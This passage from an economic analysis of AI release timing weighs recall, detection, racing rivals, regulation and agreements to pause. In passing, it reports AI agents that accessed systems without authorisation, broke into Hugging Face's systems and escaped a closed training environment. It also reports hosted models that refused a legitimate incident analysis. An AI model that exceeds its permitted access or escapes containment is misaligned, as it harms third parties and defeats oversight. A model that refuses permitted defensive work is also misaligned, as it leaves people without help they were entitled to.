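- h is the harm it does before anyone can react.
- L is the further harm it would do if nobody withdrew it.
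- q is the probability that the company detects the harm in time to withdraw the model.
- r is the share of L that withdrawal prevents.
- k is the cost of withdrawal.
- d is the discount factor for the next period.

Consider first a harmful model that the company has already released. With probability q the company notices and withdraws it, which costs k and leaves (1 − r)L of the later harm. With probability 1 − q it notices nothing, and the whole of L follows. The expected later loss is

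q[(1 − r)L + k] + (1 − q)L = (1 − qr)L + qk.

This loss falls in the next period, so it counts at d times its size. Adding the immediate harm gives the expected loss from releasing a harmful model:

X = h + d[(1 − qr)L + qk].

If the model is safe, it brings later benefits G. Releasing now is therefore worth b − pX + d(1 − p)G. A company that waits will release only a safe model, so waiting is worth d(1 − p)G. That term is in both sums and cancels. Releasing now is better if b exceeds pX, or

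p < b / (h + d[(1 − qr)L + qk]).

This is Bernanke's rule again, with b as the loss from delay and X as the size of the mistake. As in Freeman's land example, the later benefits of a safe model do not affect when to release it.

Let b = 1, h = 2, L = 100, k = 1 and d = 0.95. If the company cannot recall anything, it never incurs k, and X is 2 + 0.95 × 100 = 97. It should release only if p is below 1/97, or about 1%. The table adds three cases in which it can recall the model.

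| What the company can do after release | q | r | X | Highest acceptable p | Confidence needed that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | – | 0 | 97.0 | 1.0% | 99% |
| Good recall, poor detection | 0.5 | 0.95 | 52.4 | 1.9% | 98% |
| Good recall, good detection | 0.9 | 0.95 | 16.6 | 6.0% | 94% |
| Perfect recall and detection | 1 | 1 | 2.95 | 34% | 66% |

With a 5% chance of harm, the company should release the model now in the last two cases and wait in the first two.

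Ex-ante assurance must bring the chance of harm within the limit in the last column. Suppose the company put that chance at 10% before any tests, and that a safe model always passes them. With good recall and detection, a pass is enough if the tests would catch about 42% of harmful models. With poor detection they must catch about 82%, and with no recall about 91%. With perfect recall and detection the company needs no tests, because 10% is below the limit.

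The 1% limit is strict because the company can wait for an answer. If it had to choose between publishing the weights now and never publishing them, and a safe model would later bring benefits of 20, it could accept up to a 17% chance of harm. An analyst who ignored the option to wait would use this higher limit.

### Recall without detection

In the formula, q and r affect the later harm only through their product. A developer who would notice only one fault in ten, but could then stop 95% of the later harm, faces a limit of 1.1%. The limit is also 1.1% for a developer who has published the weights and would notice nine faults in ten, but could then stop only 10% of the later harm. The two releases therefore need almost the same assurance beforehand, although only the first can formally be revoked.

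Hosting a model therefore does little to reduce the testing a developer needs to do, unless the developer can also show that it would notice the harms in question. Some developers took weeks or months to find out what their agents had done, so developers should have to show this for each kind of harm. A developer might reasonably assume a high q for rude replies, which users report, and a low q for an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

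Spending on detection and spending on recall are also worth more together than separately. Suppose p is 3% and recall is good. With q at 0.5, the company should wait. If better monitoring raised q to 0.9, releasing now would be worth 0.50 more than waiting, so the company should pay up to half of what an early release brings in for that monitoring. If it could recall nothing, the same monitoring would not help it decide, although a warning might still help victims protect themselves.

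The limit rises fastest as withdrawal comes close to stopping all the later harm. With perfect detection, the limit is 13% if withdrawal stops 95% of that harm, 21% if it stops 98%, and 34% if it stops all of it. This is because 2% of the later harm in this example is as much as all the harm done before anyone can react.

### Investment that is nearly reversible

Economists had found a similar pattern in ordinary investment. In 1996 Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly analysed a firm that can sell capital, such as machines, only for less than the purchase price, a case they called costly reversibility. The firm buys when an extra unit of capital would earn more than an upper limit, sells when it would earn less than a lower limit, and otherwise does neither. If the purchase and resale prices are equal, the two limits are also equal, and the firm only needs to compare what capital earns today with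 what it costs to hold today.

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, illustrate this with a project that a firm must open or close as a whole. It costs $1 million, produces 10 million units a year and has no running costs, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm can always recover the full $1 million, it should open when the price is above 1 cent a unit, since revenue then exceeds the $100,000 annual interest, and close when the price is below that. Uncertainty about future prices does not change this threshold.

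If the firm gets back only 98% of its outlay, it should open at about 1.2 cents and close at about 0.8. If it gets nothing back, their formula gives an opening price of about 1.43 cents, and the firm should never close. Losing 2% of the outlay moves the opening price about halfway to its level for a wholly irreversible project. If the firm gets back half its outlay, the opening price is barely lower than if it gets back nothing.

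Even a small cost makes it worth holding off, but for a different reason than in the release calculation. Prices move all the time, so a firm that opened and closed at every small change would pay the 2% repeatedly. An AI release would resemble this if the developer expected to withdraw and restore the model many times.

Davis and Cairns call full reversibility a fiction and conclude that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones. Full reversibility is also a fiction for AI, since even a hosted model does some harm before anyone can react. But their conclusion is too strong for release decisions. In the table, good but imperfect recall and detection raise the acceptable chance of harm from 1% to 6%, which is far below 34% but enough to change many decisions.

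### What else moves the limit

Reversibility matters less when most of the harm comes at once. If h were 20 instead of 2, the limit would be just under 5% with perfect recall and detection, and 0.9% with no recall. A developer whose model could help one user do great damage in a single act therefore needs strong assurance whatever the form of release.

Reversibility also matters less when the later harm is modest. If L is 3, as it might be for an AI model that sometimes gives bad tax advice, the limit is 21% with no recall and 31% with good recall and detection. A developer of such a model has little reason to test an open release much more thoroughly than a hosted one.

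Customers' dependence on an AI model raises k. With good recall and detection, raising k from 1 to 50 lowers the limit from 6% to 1.7%. If withdrawal would cost more than the harm it prevents, the developer will not withdraw the model, and the limit is the same as for open weights. A company that expects heavy dependence should therefore do more testing before release, even though it keeps every copy on its own servers.

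False alarms have a similar effect. Suppose k is 5 and the company's monitoring leads it to withdraw one safe model in ten, which it restores once it discovers the mistake. With f as the chance of a false alarm, the limit becomes

p < (b − dfk) / (X − dfk),

which is 2.7%, compared with 5.0% if there were no false alarms. A company can easily raise q by reacting to every complaint, but it will then pay k more often for nothing.

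If the tests give no false alarms, the limit rises in proportion to b. The limit with no recall is about 5% if five times as much is lost by waiting, either because the tests take five times as long or because patients urgently need the product.

### When waiting teaches little

So far, waiting has revealed the truth. Suppose now that it reveals nothing, because the company can learn only from real users, and that it would release the model next period anyway. Suppose also that the later harm L depends on the date and not on when the release began. A company that waits avoids h. But if the model is harmful, the whole of L then follows, because nobody had a chance to notice the problem earlier. The advantage of releasing now is

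b − ph + pdq(rL − k).

Waiting avoids only the expected early harm, ph, and gives up both b and the chance of an early withdrawal. With p at 5% and good recall and detection, waiting avoids 0.1 and gives up 5.0, of which 4.0 is the lost chance to withdraw early. With no recall, it avoids 0.1 and gives up 1.0. The company should release now in both cases, and here better recall makes early release more attractive because the company can act on what it learns.

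This assumes that the company would release anyway. At p = 5%, a release next period without recall is justified only if a safe model's later benefits exceed about 5.3. If the benefits were only 4 and nobody could learn anything beforehand, the company should never publish the weights. Expected harm alone would justify this, without any quasi-option value.

Most tests reveal something but not everything. Suppose that waiting allows a test that catches a harmful model with probability t and never fails a safe one, and that the company releases any model that passes. The limit becomes

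p < b / (h + d[(t − qr)L + qk]).

The choice now depends on how t, the share of later harm the test would prevent, compares with qr, the share that detection and withdrawal would prevent. If t is 0.5, the limit with no recall rises to 2%. With good recall and poor detection, qr is 0.475, and the limit rises from 1.9% to 21%. With good recall and good detection, qr is 0.855. Detection and withdrawal would then prevent more of the later harm than the test, so the company should release now whenever it would release after a pass.

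The last result favors early release because it assumes that a late release cannot be withdrawn. If the company could monitor a later release just as well, a fault the test missed would do the same harm one period later, so waiting would avoid half of the expected loss and postpone the other half. The limit would then be about 11% with good recall and detection, and still about 2% with no recall. Even a mediocre test can therefore be worth waiting for, but the argument for releasing at once is stronger if the developer's monitoring clearly outperforms its tests.

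### Patches and pivots

Companies already treat reversible and less reversible changes differently, for their own reasons. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) tries to explain why AI companies go quiet for long periods, release several small updates, and occasionally make a major change. In his theoretical model, a firm watches a private measure of its technical quality and reputation. If the measure falls to a lower trigger, the firm makes a patch, a cheap and easily reversible change such as some extra training. If it rises to an upper trigger, the firm makes a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. Between the triggers, the firm waits.

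A condition like the one behind McDonald and Siegel's threshold determines each trigger. Debt does not change the timing of a patch that a new owner could easily reverse after a takeover. It can distort the timing of a pivot, but the loss never exceeds the new owner's switching cost.

Buhai also lets the firm choose how often it publishes test results on performance and safety. He predicts that it will openly stop publishing for a short time just before a major change, then resume with the release. He proposes checking this against companies' release notes and evaluation reports. If he is right, outsiders will have the least new evidence shortly before the releases that need the most assurance, so a regulator could not rely on what companies choose to publish.

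The firm in this account maximises its own value, so its triggers are not safety standards. In the release calculation, suppose the company gets all of b and bears all of k, but bears only a tenth of the harm. It would then publish weights if the chance of harm was at most 10%, instead of 1%, and release a hosted model with good recall and detection if the chance was at most 41%, instead of 6%. It would still require more assurance for the less reversible release, but far too little for either.

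### Harm that review and reversal cannot reach

Some economists argue that certain harms cannot be adequately corrected afterwards. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both of the US Federal Reserve system, consider AI agents that act for a company, for example by making payments. They start from how banks manage the risk of relying on faulty models. A bank can hold capital against losses because money can replace lost money, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar can make up for an irreversible harm.

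In their model, a company can review an agent's actions, make their consequences easier to reverse, or make a type of action impossible. The company also sets a limit on expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 1% of the agent's sessions. They prove that if the irreversible harms alone exceed this limit, no combination of review and reversal can meet it, so the company must make some types of action impossible.

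In an invented example, the limit on average harm in the worst 1% of sessions is $2,500. In the worst scenario the example allows, 0.59% of sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average harm across that 1% is at least $29,500, nearly twelve times the limit. In the simulation, where most such transfers are larger, the average is about $148,000. The company can check this before it builds anything, because the result does not depend on how much it spends on review.

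The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, and Nagaraj and Lee are open about how much this matters. If reviewers can block some transfers beforehand, the bound is multiplied by the share they miss. In the example, reviewers would have to block at least 92% of such transfers to bring the bound under $2,500, and about 98% to bring the simulated figure under it. A bank that requires a person to approve each large payment might manage that. The claim "cannot replace prevention" therefore does not hold for every system, and designers would have to defend it for their own.

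The word "cannot" is also accurate only when there is a fixed limit. The release calculation has none, so a large enough b can justify any risk. But its h is like the irreversible transfer, because neither q nor r reduces it. If a regulator refused to accept an expected immediate harm, ph, above 0.1, the company would need p to be at most 5% when h is 2, instead of 34%, even with perfect detection and recall.

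Prevention lowers h directly. A company could deny an agent permission to send money abroad, or pass such payments to a separate system with its own authorisation. If this cut h from 20 to 2, the limit with perfect recall and detection would rise from about 5% back to 34%. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want companies to rank agents by how long they act without a human check, how reversible their actions are, and how far a failure could spread. An agent that drafts memos may need very different assurance from one that makes final payments, even if both run on the same AI model.

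Their simulations also suggest that reassuring test results can mislead. In one simulation, enough review and reversal brought the harm exceeded in only 1% of sessions below $2,500, but the average harm in the worst 1% never fell below that amount because the irreversible transfers were rare but very large. A standard based only on the 99th percentile could approve such an agent. In their example, review alone left about 6.6 irreversible failures per 10,000 sessions, which seems low but amounts to about 660 a year for a company with a million sessions a year.

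### Lighter duties for open models in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. It exempts some developers who publish their model's weights, along with information on its design and use, under a free and open-source licence. These developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or a guide for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

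The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have such risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

On the release calculation alone, it seems backwards to ask less of a developer who cannot recall its model. The exemption is easier to defend if L is small for models below the threshold, since recall then makes little difference to the assurance needed. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders examine the model, which replaces some of the missing documentation. But the threshold is based on computing power, which is at best a rough guide to L. A small model trained for work with viruses could fall below the threshold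 and still be dangerous.

Above the threshold, equal duties are probably too lenient towards open models or too strict towards hosted ones. In the example, an open model would need 99% confidence and a hosted model with the same L would need 94%. Incident reporting also does less good for an open model, because it improves detection without making recall easier. The Act's preamble covers part of this problem. It says that developers should notify regulators early, and that this is especially important for planned open-source releases because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out afterwards.

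### Approval before release in the United States

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced AI model and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim et al. say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

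An approval rule gives the decision to someone who can count all of the harm, which a company bearing a tenth of it would not do. It also applies before the weights are public, the only time a regulator can stop an open release. Its drawback is that all developers have to wait for approval, including those who could withdraw a model quickly and would notice if they needed to.

How much is lost depends on whether the regulator requires the same confidence from every developer. With p at 3%, releasing a hosted model with good recall and detection is worth 0.50 more than waiting, while publishing the weights is worth 1.91 less. A single limit of 1% on p would delay the hosted model needlessly, though the loss could never exceed b, which is 1. A single limit of 6% would allow some open releases that are worth nearly 5 less than waiting. If the regulator can have only one standard, the strict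 one leads to smaller mistakes in this example. The regulator would do better to set the standard after asking each developer what it could detect, how fast, and how much harm a withdrawal would stop.

Another American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on withdrawal. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow AI models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. In the release calculation, incident reports raise q and the technical means raise r, so the two requirements complement each other. They could justify a higher limit on p for a hosted model, but they would have almost no effect on copies of published weights.

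A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, combines the two approaches. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use makes sense for agents that can reach outside systems, because some of their actions are irreversible even if no customer ever uses the model. The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would bring the company's own limit on p closer to society's.

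This bill would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, a halting order could stop a hosted model in use. It could also stop a planned open release if officials recognised the danger in time, but nobody would yet be required to produce the evidence they would need to do so.

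## What waiting is worth when others may release first

The release calculation assumed that nobody else would release a similar model while the company waited, but often somebody would. Losing customers to a rival matters mainly to the company, but the rival's release can also do the harm that the company was waiting to avoid, and that matters to everyone.

In an earlier example, six months of tests would cost the company 20 in revenue and its customers 15 in lost use, but would save everyone together an expected 50. Suppose a rival will release a similar model just before the tests end and permanently take customers worth 40 from the company. Waiting would then cost the company 60 instead of 20. But the rival gains the 40 that the company loses, so waiting still costs everyone together 35 and saves them an expected 50.

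The answer changes if the rival's model may have the same flaw. If a flaw in the company's model has a 60% chance of being in the rival's too, the tests save an expected 20, and releasing immediately is better for everyone combined. Competition can therefore make waiting much less worthwhile for a developer without making it less useful to society.

### Racing for an option

A firm gains from waiting only if the opportunity is still there when it decides to act. In Pindyck's widget example, waiting a year was worth 386 and building at once was worth 300. If the chance that a rival will take the whole market during the year is above about 22%, the firm should build at once. McDonald and Siegel treated such a loss as a random event. In an option game, which combines real options with game theory, the loss results from the decision of another firm, which also fears losing the market.

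Suppose two firms could each build the factory, and whoever builds first gets the whole market. If one plans to wait a year, the other does best to build today and take the 300. Each knows this, so neither can safely wait. If the widget price had been climbing gradually, with the same odds of a later rise or fall, one firm would have built at a price of about 73, where a factory only just repays its cost, so the option worth 386 to a firm on its own would be worth nothing to either. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of race, called preemption, in 1985.

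Competition does not always eliminate the value of waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a 2002 result by the economist Helen Weeds that two firms with a risky research project both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. Weeds compared the firms to marathon runners who keep pace with each other and put off the sprint.

### How early rivals release

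Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, calculates how much earlier a firm might release when it is racing a competitor. Two firms each develop an AI model whose quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly toward 1. The harm from a release is the square of the model's shortfall from 1. The firm that releases first gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. Both discount future payoffs at 10% per unit of time.

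A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. The best time for society is 2.64. With a rival, the race starts at the time t when a poor model released first earns as much as a good one released second:

0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × (1 − e^(−2.4)).

The solution is 0.38. It would rise to about 1.05 if the first firm got only 55% of the market, and fall to about 0.17 if there were three firms and the two later ones got 15% each.

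The table gives the results for several policies. The tax equals the harm from the release.

| Policy | Release time | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Tax on harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| Binding joint commitment to wait | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19, model frozen | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |

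In this model, nearly all the loss without rules comes from the race. A lone firm that ignored safety would do almost as well as the best policy, because the same work makes the product both better and safer. With real AI systems, some dangers grow with ability, so a lone developer might also release much too early.

The example probably also overstates the damage from racing. Qi has both firms release at 0.38, but a firm that expected its rival to do so would earn more by waiting until 2.40 and accepting the smaller share. If only one firm released early, the loss to society would be roughly half as large.

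The last row shows Qi's most surprising result. If a regulator makes each firm wait between announcing that its model is finished and releasing it, and bars changes to the model in the meantime, the firms race to announce. They release their models at the same time as before but stop improving them earlier.

Qi qualifies this result by noting that the delay would improve quality if the firms could keep working on their models during it. The review in the example also never rejects a model, and Qi accepts that a review that filtered out bad models might be worthwhile. The delay in the example produces no information anyone can act on, so it has no quasi-option value. A minimum standard works better here because a firm gains nothing by finishing early with a model that fails it.

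### The suicide region

Tan studies a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything the human mind can do. Two players, such as the United States and China, can each release an AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize V, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

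leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The players' combined expected payoff counts the loss twice, so it is positive only if V is above [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

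Suppose I is 9, π is 90% and D is 1,000. A player will race for any prize above 10, even though it should expect a net loss from releasing unless the prize is above 121. For both players together, release is worthwhile only if the prize is above 232. Tan calls the range from 10 to 121 the "suicide region". If D doubles, the top of the range rises to 232 and the bottom stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without discouraging anyone from racing.

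This result depends on each player believing that the other is certain to release an equally dangerous AGI at once. Suppose a player thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and that otherwise nobody will release one. Leading then adds 20 to its expected loss from catastrophe, and it will race only for a prize above about 32. A larger D would now raise that threshold. Tan answers that his game describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of coming first.

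The race gets worse when players trust their own caution more than their rivals'. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 89% chance, it expects going first to reduce its losses by 10. That is more than the cost of 9, so it would release even if the prize were worth nothing. Both players could believe that their own AGI is the safer one.

### Whom withholding delays

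Whether one developer's restraint protects society depends on who else can get a similar model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's outputs, or use a foreign model, but a small organisation's security staff often cannot do any of these.

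Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, faced this problem in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the request as an attack. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a withheld AI model at a rate λS per year, and defenders at a rate λD. The average wait is one divided by the rate. If ρ is the discount rate, a group with rate λ can expect a discounted time with the substitute of

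λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

A group's expected discounted time with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it gains access, so withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. In the baseline, λS is 0.95 per year and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. At the baseline discount rate of 35%, the adversaries' advantage is a little over two months of discounted time.

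That does not settle whether to release. After a year of withholding, an adversary would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender a 50% chance, so if the model were equally useful to both, a release would help defenders somewhat more. But it would help opportunists most, since they would misuse a model only if it were easy to get and would rarely have found a substitute.

Commey compares four policies by their discounted benefits minus harms and applies a separate one-time cost to releases that nobody can recall. In the baseline, this cost is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for open weights with minimal restrictions. Casual users often leave the safeguards in place, although skilled users can remove them.

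| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of 2,048 settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights (a 1.72-year window in the baseline) | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights, at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The window for defenders helps if they install protection before adversaries find a substitute. In the baseline, defenders have about a 72% chance of doing so. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance would be only 11%, however long the window lasted. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

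The baseline ranking depends heavily on the no-recall cost. Postponing the open release for 1.72 years lowers that cost from 0.38 to about 0.21 in today's terms, a reduction larger than the window's lead over an immediate release. If the cost were above about 0.73, controlled access would beat an immediate release with safeguards. The planner in this model never changes course after learning more about the danger, so any quasi-option value would have to be included in the no-recall cost, whose size is an assumption.

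The shares in the last column come from varying thirteen inputs at once. They count points within ranges that Commey chose, and nobody has measured where the real values lie, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. Opportunistic misuse affects the results more than substitution by adversaries does. In the main set, controlled access is best in 2.5% of the settings with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most, while faster substitution lowers its share from 25.3% to 12.9%. A developer who defends an open release by pointing to well-equipped adversaries therefore also needs an estimate of opportunistic misuse.

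### If an equivalent model is coming anyway

The same consideration fits into the release calculation. Let s be the probability that an equivalent model arrives next period whatever the company does, and would then do the same later harm. If nobody can recall either model, waiting prevents only a share 1 − s of that harm on average. Releasing now is better than waiting if

p < b / [h + d(1 − s)L].

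The other numbers are as before (b = 1, h = 2, L = 100 and d = 0.95).

| Chance of an equivalent model next period | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 14.8% |
| 100% | 50% |

When s is 0.8, the limit rises from about 1% to about 5%. The company that sees a 5% chance of harm should still wait, but only barely. Even if the other model is certain to come, the limit is 50%, because releasing early still makes the immediate harm happen sooner.

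The other model must be able to do the same harm. A rival's model of similar strength will probably share a dangerous ability, such as finding weaknesses in software, but it may not share a fault particular to this model, such as a tendency to break into systems it was told to leave alone. The other model must also be usable. Commey notes that the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

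For hacking ability, a figure as high as 80% could be reasonable if a period is six months. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 evaluations, the lag was six to ten months. But this is the lag between releases, and an adversary may need more time to put a new model to use, or less if it can steal one.

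Waiting can also reduce the harm from a rival's model. If the company's tests confirm the danger, it can warn potential victims before the rival releases. If the warning prevents a quarter of the harm that the rival's model would do, the limit falls from 4.8% to 2.5%.

### Why the claim needs evidence

A developer can easily say that someone else will soon release the same thing. It has a commercial reason to believe this, and nobody can check the prediction before the release. Overestimating s, the probability that someone else will release, can be a serious mistake because the limit on the acceptable chance of harm rises fastest when s is already high. A developer who puts s at 95% when it is really 50% will accept a chance of harm seven times too high.

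The argument can also be circular. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, each with a 3% chance of being harmful, and each developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will release. To each, releasing now looks worth 0.37 more than waiting. But each developer's 80% estimate is based on expecting the other to reason the same way. If both waited and nobody else had such a model, releasing would be worth 1.91 less than waiting.

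Each release also gives the next developer another substitute to cite. Commey notes that DeepSeek's open release of its R1 model in January 2025 shortened any advantage an American laboratory could get by withholding a similar model on its own. If a release raises the next developer's s from 50% to 80%, that developer will accept more than twice the chance of harm. The release calculation omits this effect, which a careful regulator would also count against release.

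Commey proposes that reviewers of a release should name the groups affected, list the substitutes available to each, and say what new facts would reopen the decision. This would at least turn a general remark about competition into claims that others can test.

The argument has already affected company policy. Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. That is too strong unless rivals are certain to cause the same harm just as soon. With s at 80%, a company that waits alone still prevents a fifth of the later harm. But Kaplan was right that one company's restraint achieves much less when others do not join in.

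### Agreeing to wait

An agreement can restore the option that a race destroys. In Qi's example, a binding joint commitment moves the release from 0.38 to 2.40 and raises welfare almost to its maximum. The firms also gain, because they still split the market equally but sell better products. The agreement works only if the firms can observe each other and a firm that breaks it suffers for doing so; otherwise they race as before. Agreement is easier when releasing first brings a smaller advantage and when firms are more patient.

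Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work in a race for AGI, because they leave the winner's prize unchanged. He suggests making the leader deposit money that it would forfeit if it released an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To correct the problem fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. He admits nobody could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still help. The players could also agree to share the prize, and in the example above the loser would have to get about 48% of it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to pay for faster safety research.

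Inspections would help too, since a player that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. But Tan warns that they could backfire near the end. A player that learns its rival is about to succeed might release an unsafe AGI to avoid losing.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a range of international agreements outlined by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He argued that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind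 of access its employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could supply some of the observation that Qi's agreement needs.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. They resemble the speed limits a regulator might set, except that the laboratories would agree on them among themselves.

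The proposal sensibly relies on evidence instead of a fixed wait, so like Qi's minimum standard it would give a laboratory little reason to rush out an unfinished model. But it does not yet set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or provide a penalty, so it is close to the kind of promise that Qi's firms ignore. Its suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. That could help laboratories compare their models' abilities, but it would not show whether their safeguards work.

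OpenAI has some experience of waiting alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The substitution argument was weak in that case because the pause let OpenAI deal with a failure of its own agent, and a rival's next model would not necessarily have failed in the same way.

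Agreements to wait also put competition at risk. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Rivals allowed to agree on when to release models might also find it easier to agree on prices or to set limits that newcomers cannot meet. An agreement limited to published safety thresholds, with outside evaluators, would carry less of this risk.

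Getting everyone to join an agreement will be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find this out, and ABC News lists the profit motive, competition with China and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. But an agreement can be useful even if some developers stay out. If it lowered the chance of someone else releasing an equivalent model next period from 80% to 20%, the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall from 4.8% to 1.3%, close to the limit for a company with no rivals. Developers of open-weight models might stay out and catch up later, but on the cybersecurity figures, the leading developers would still have a lead of four to seven months, about as long as the company's tests would take.
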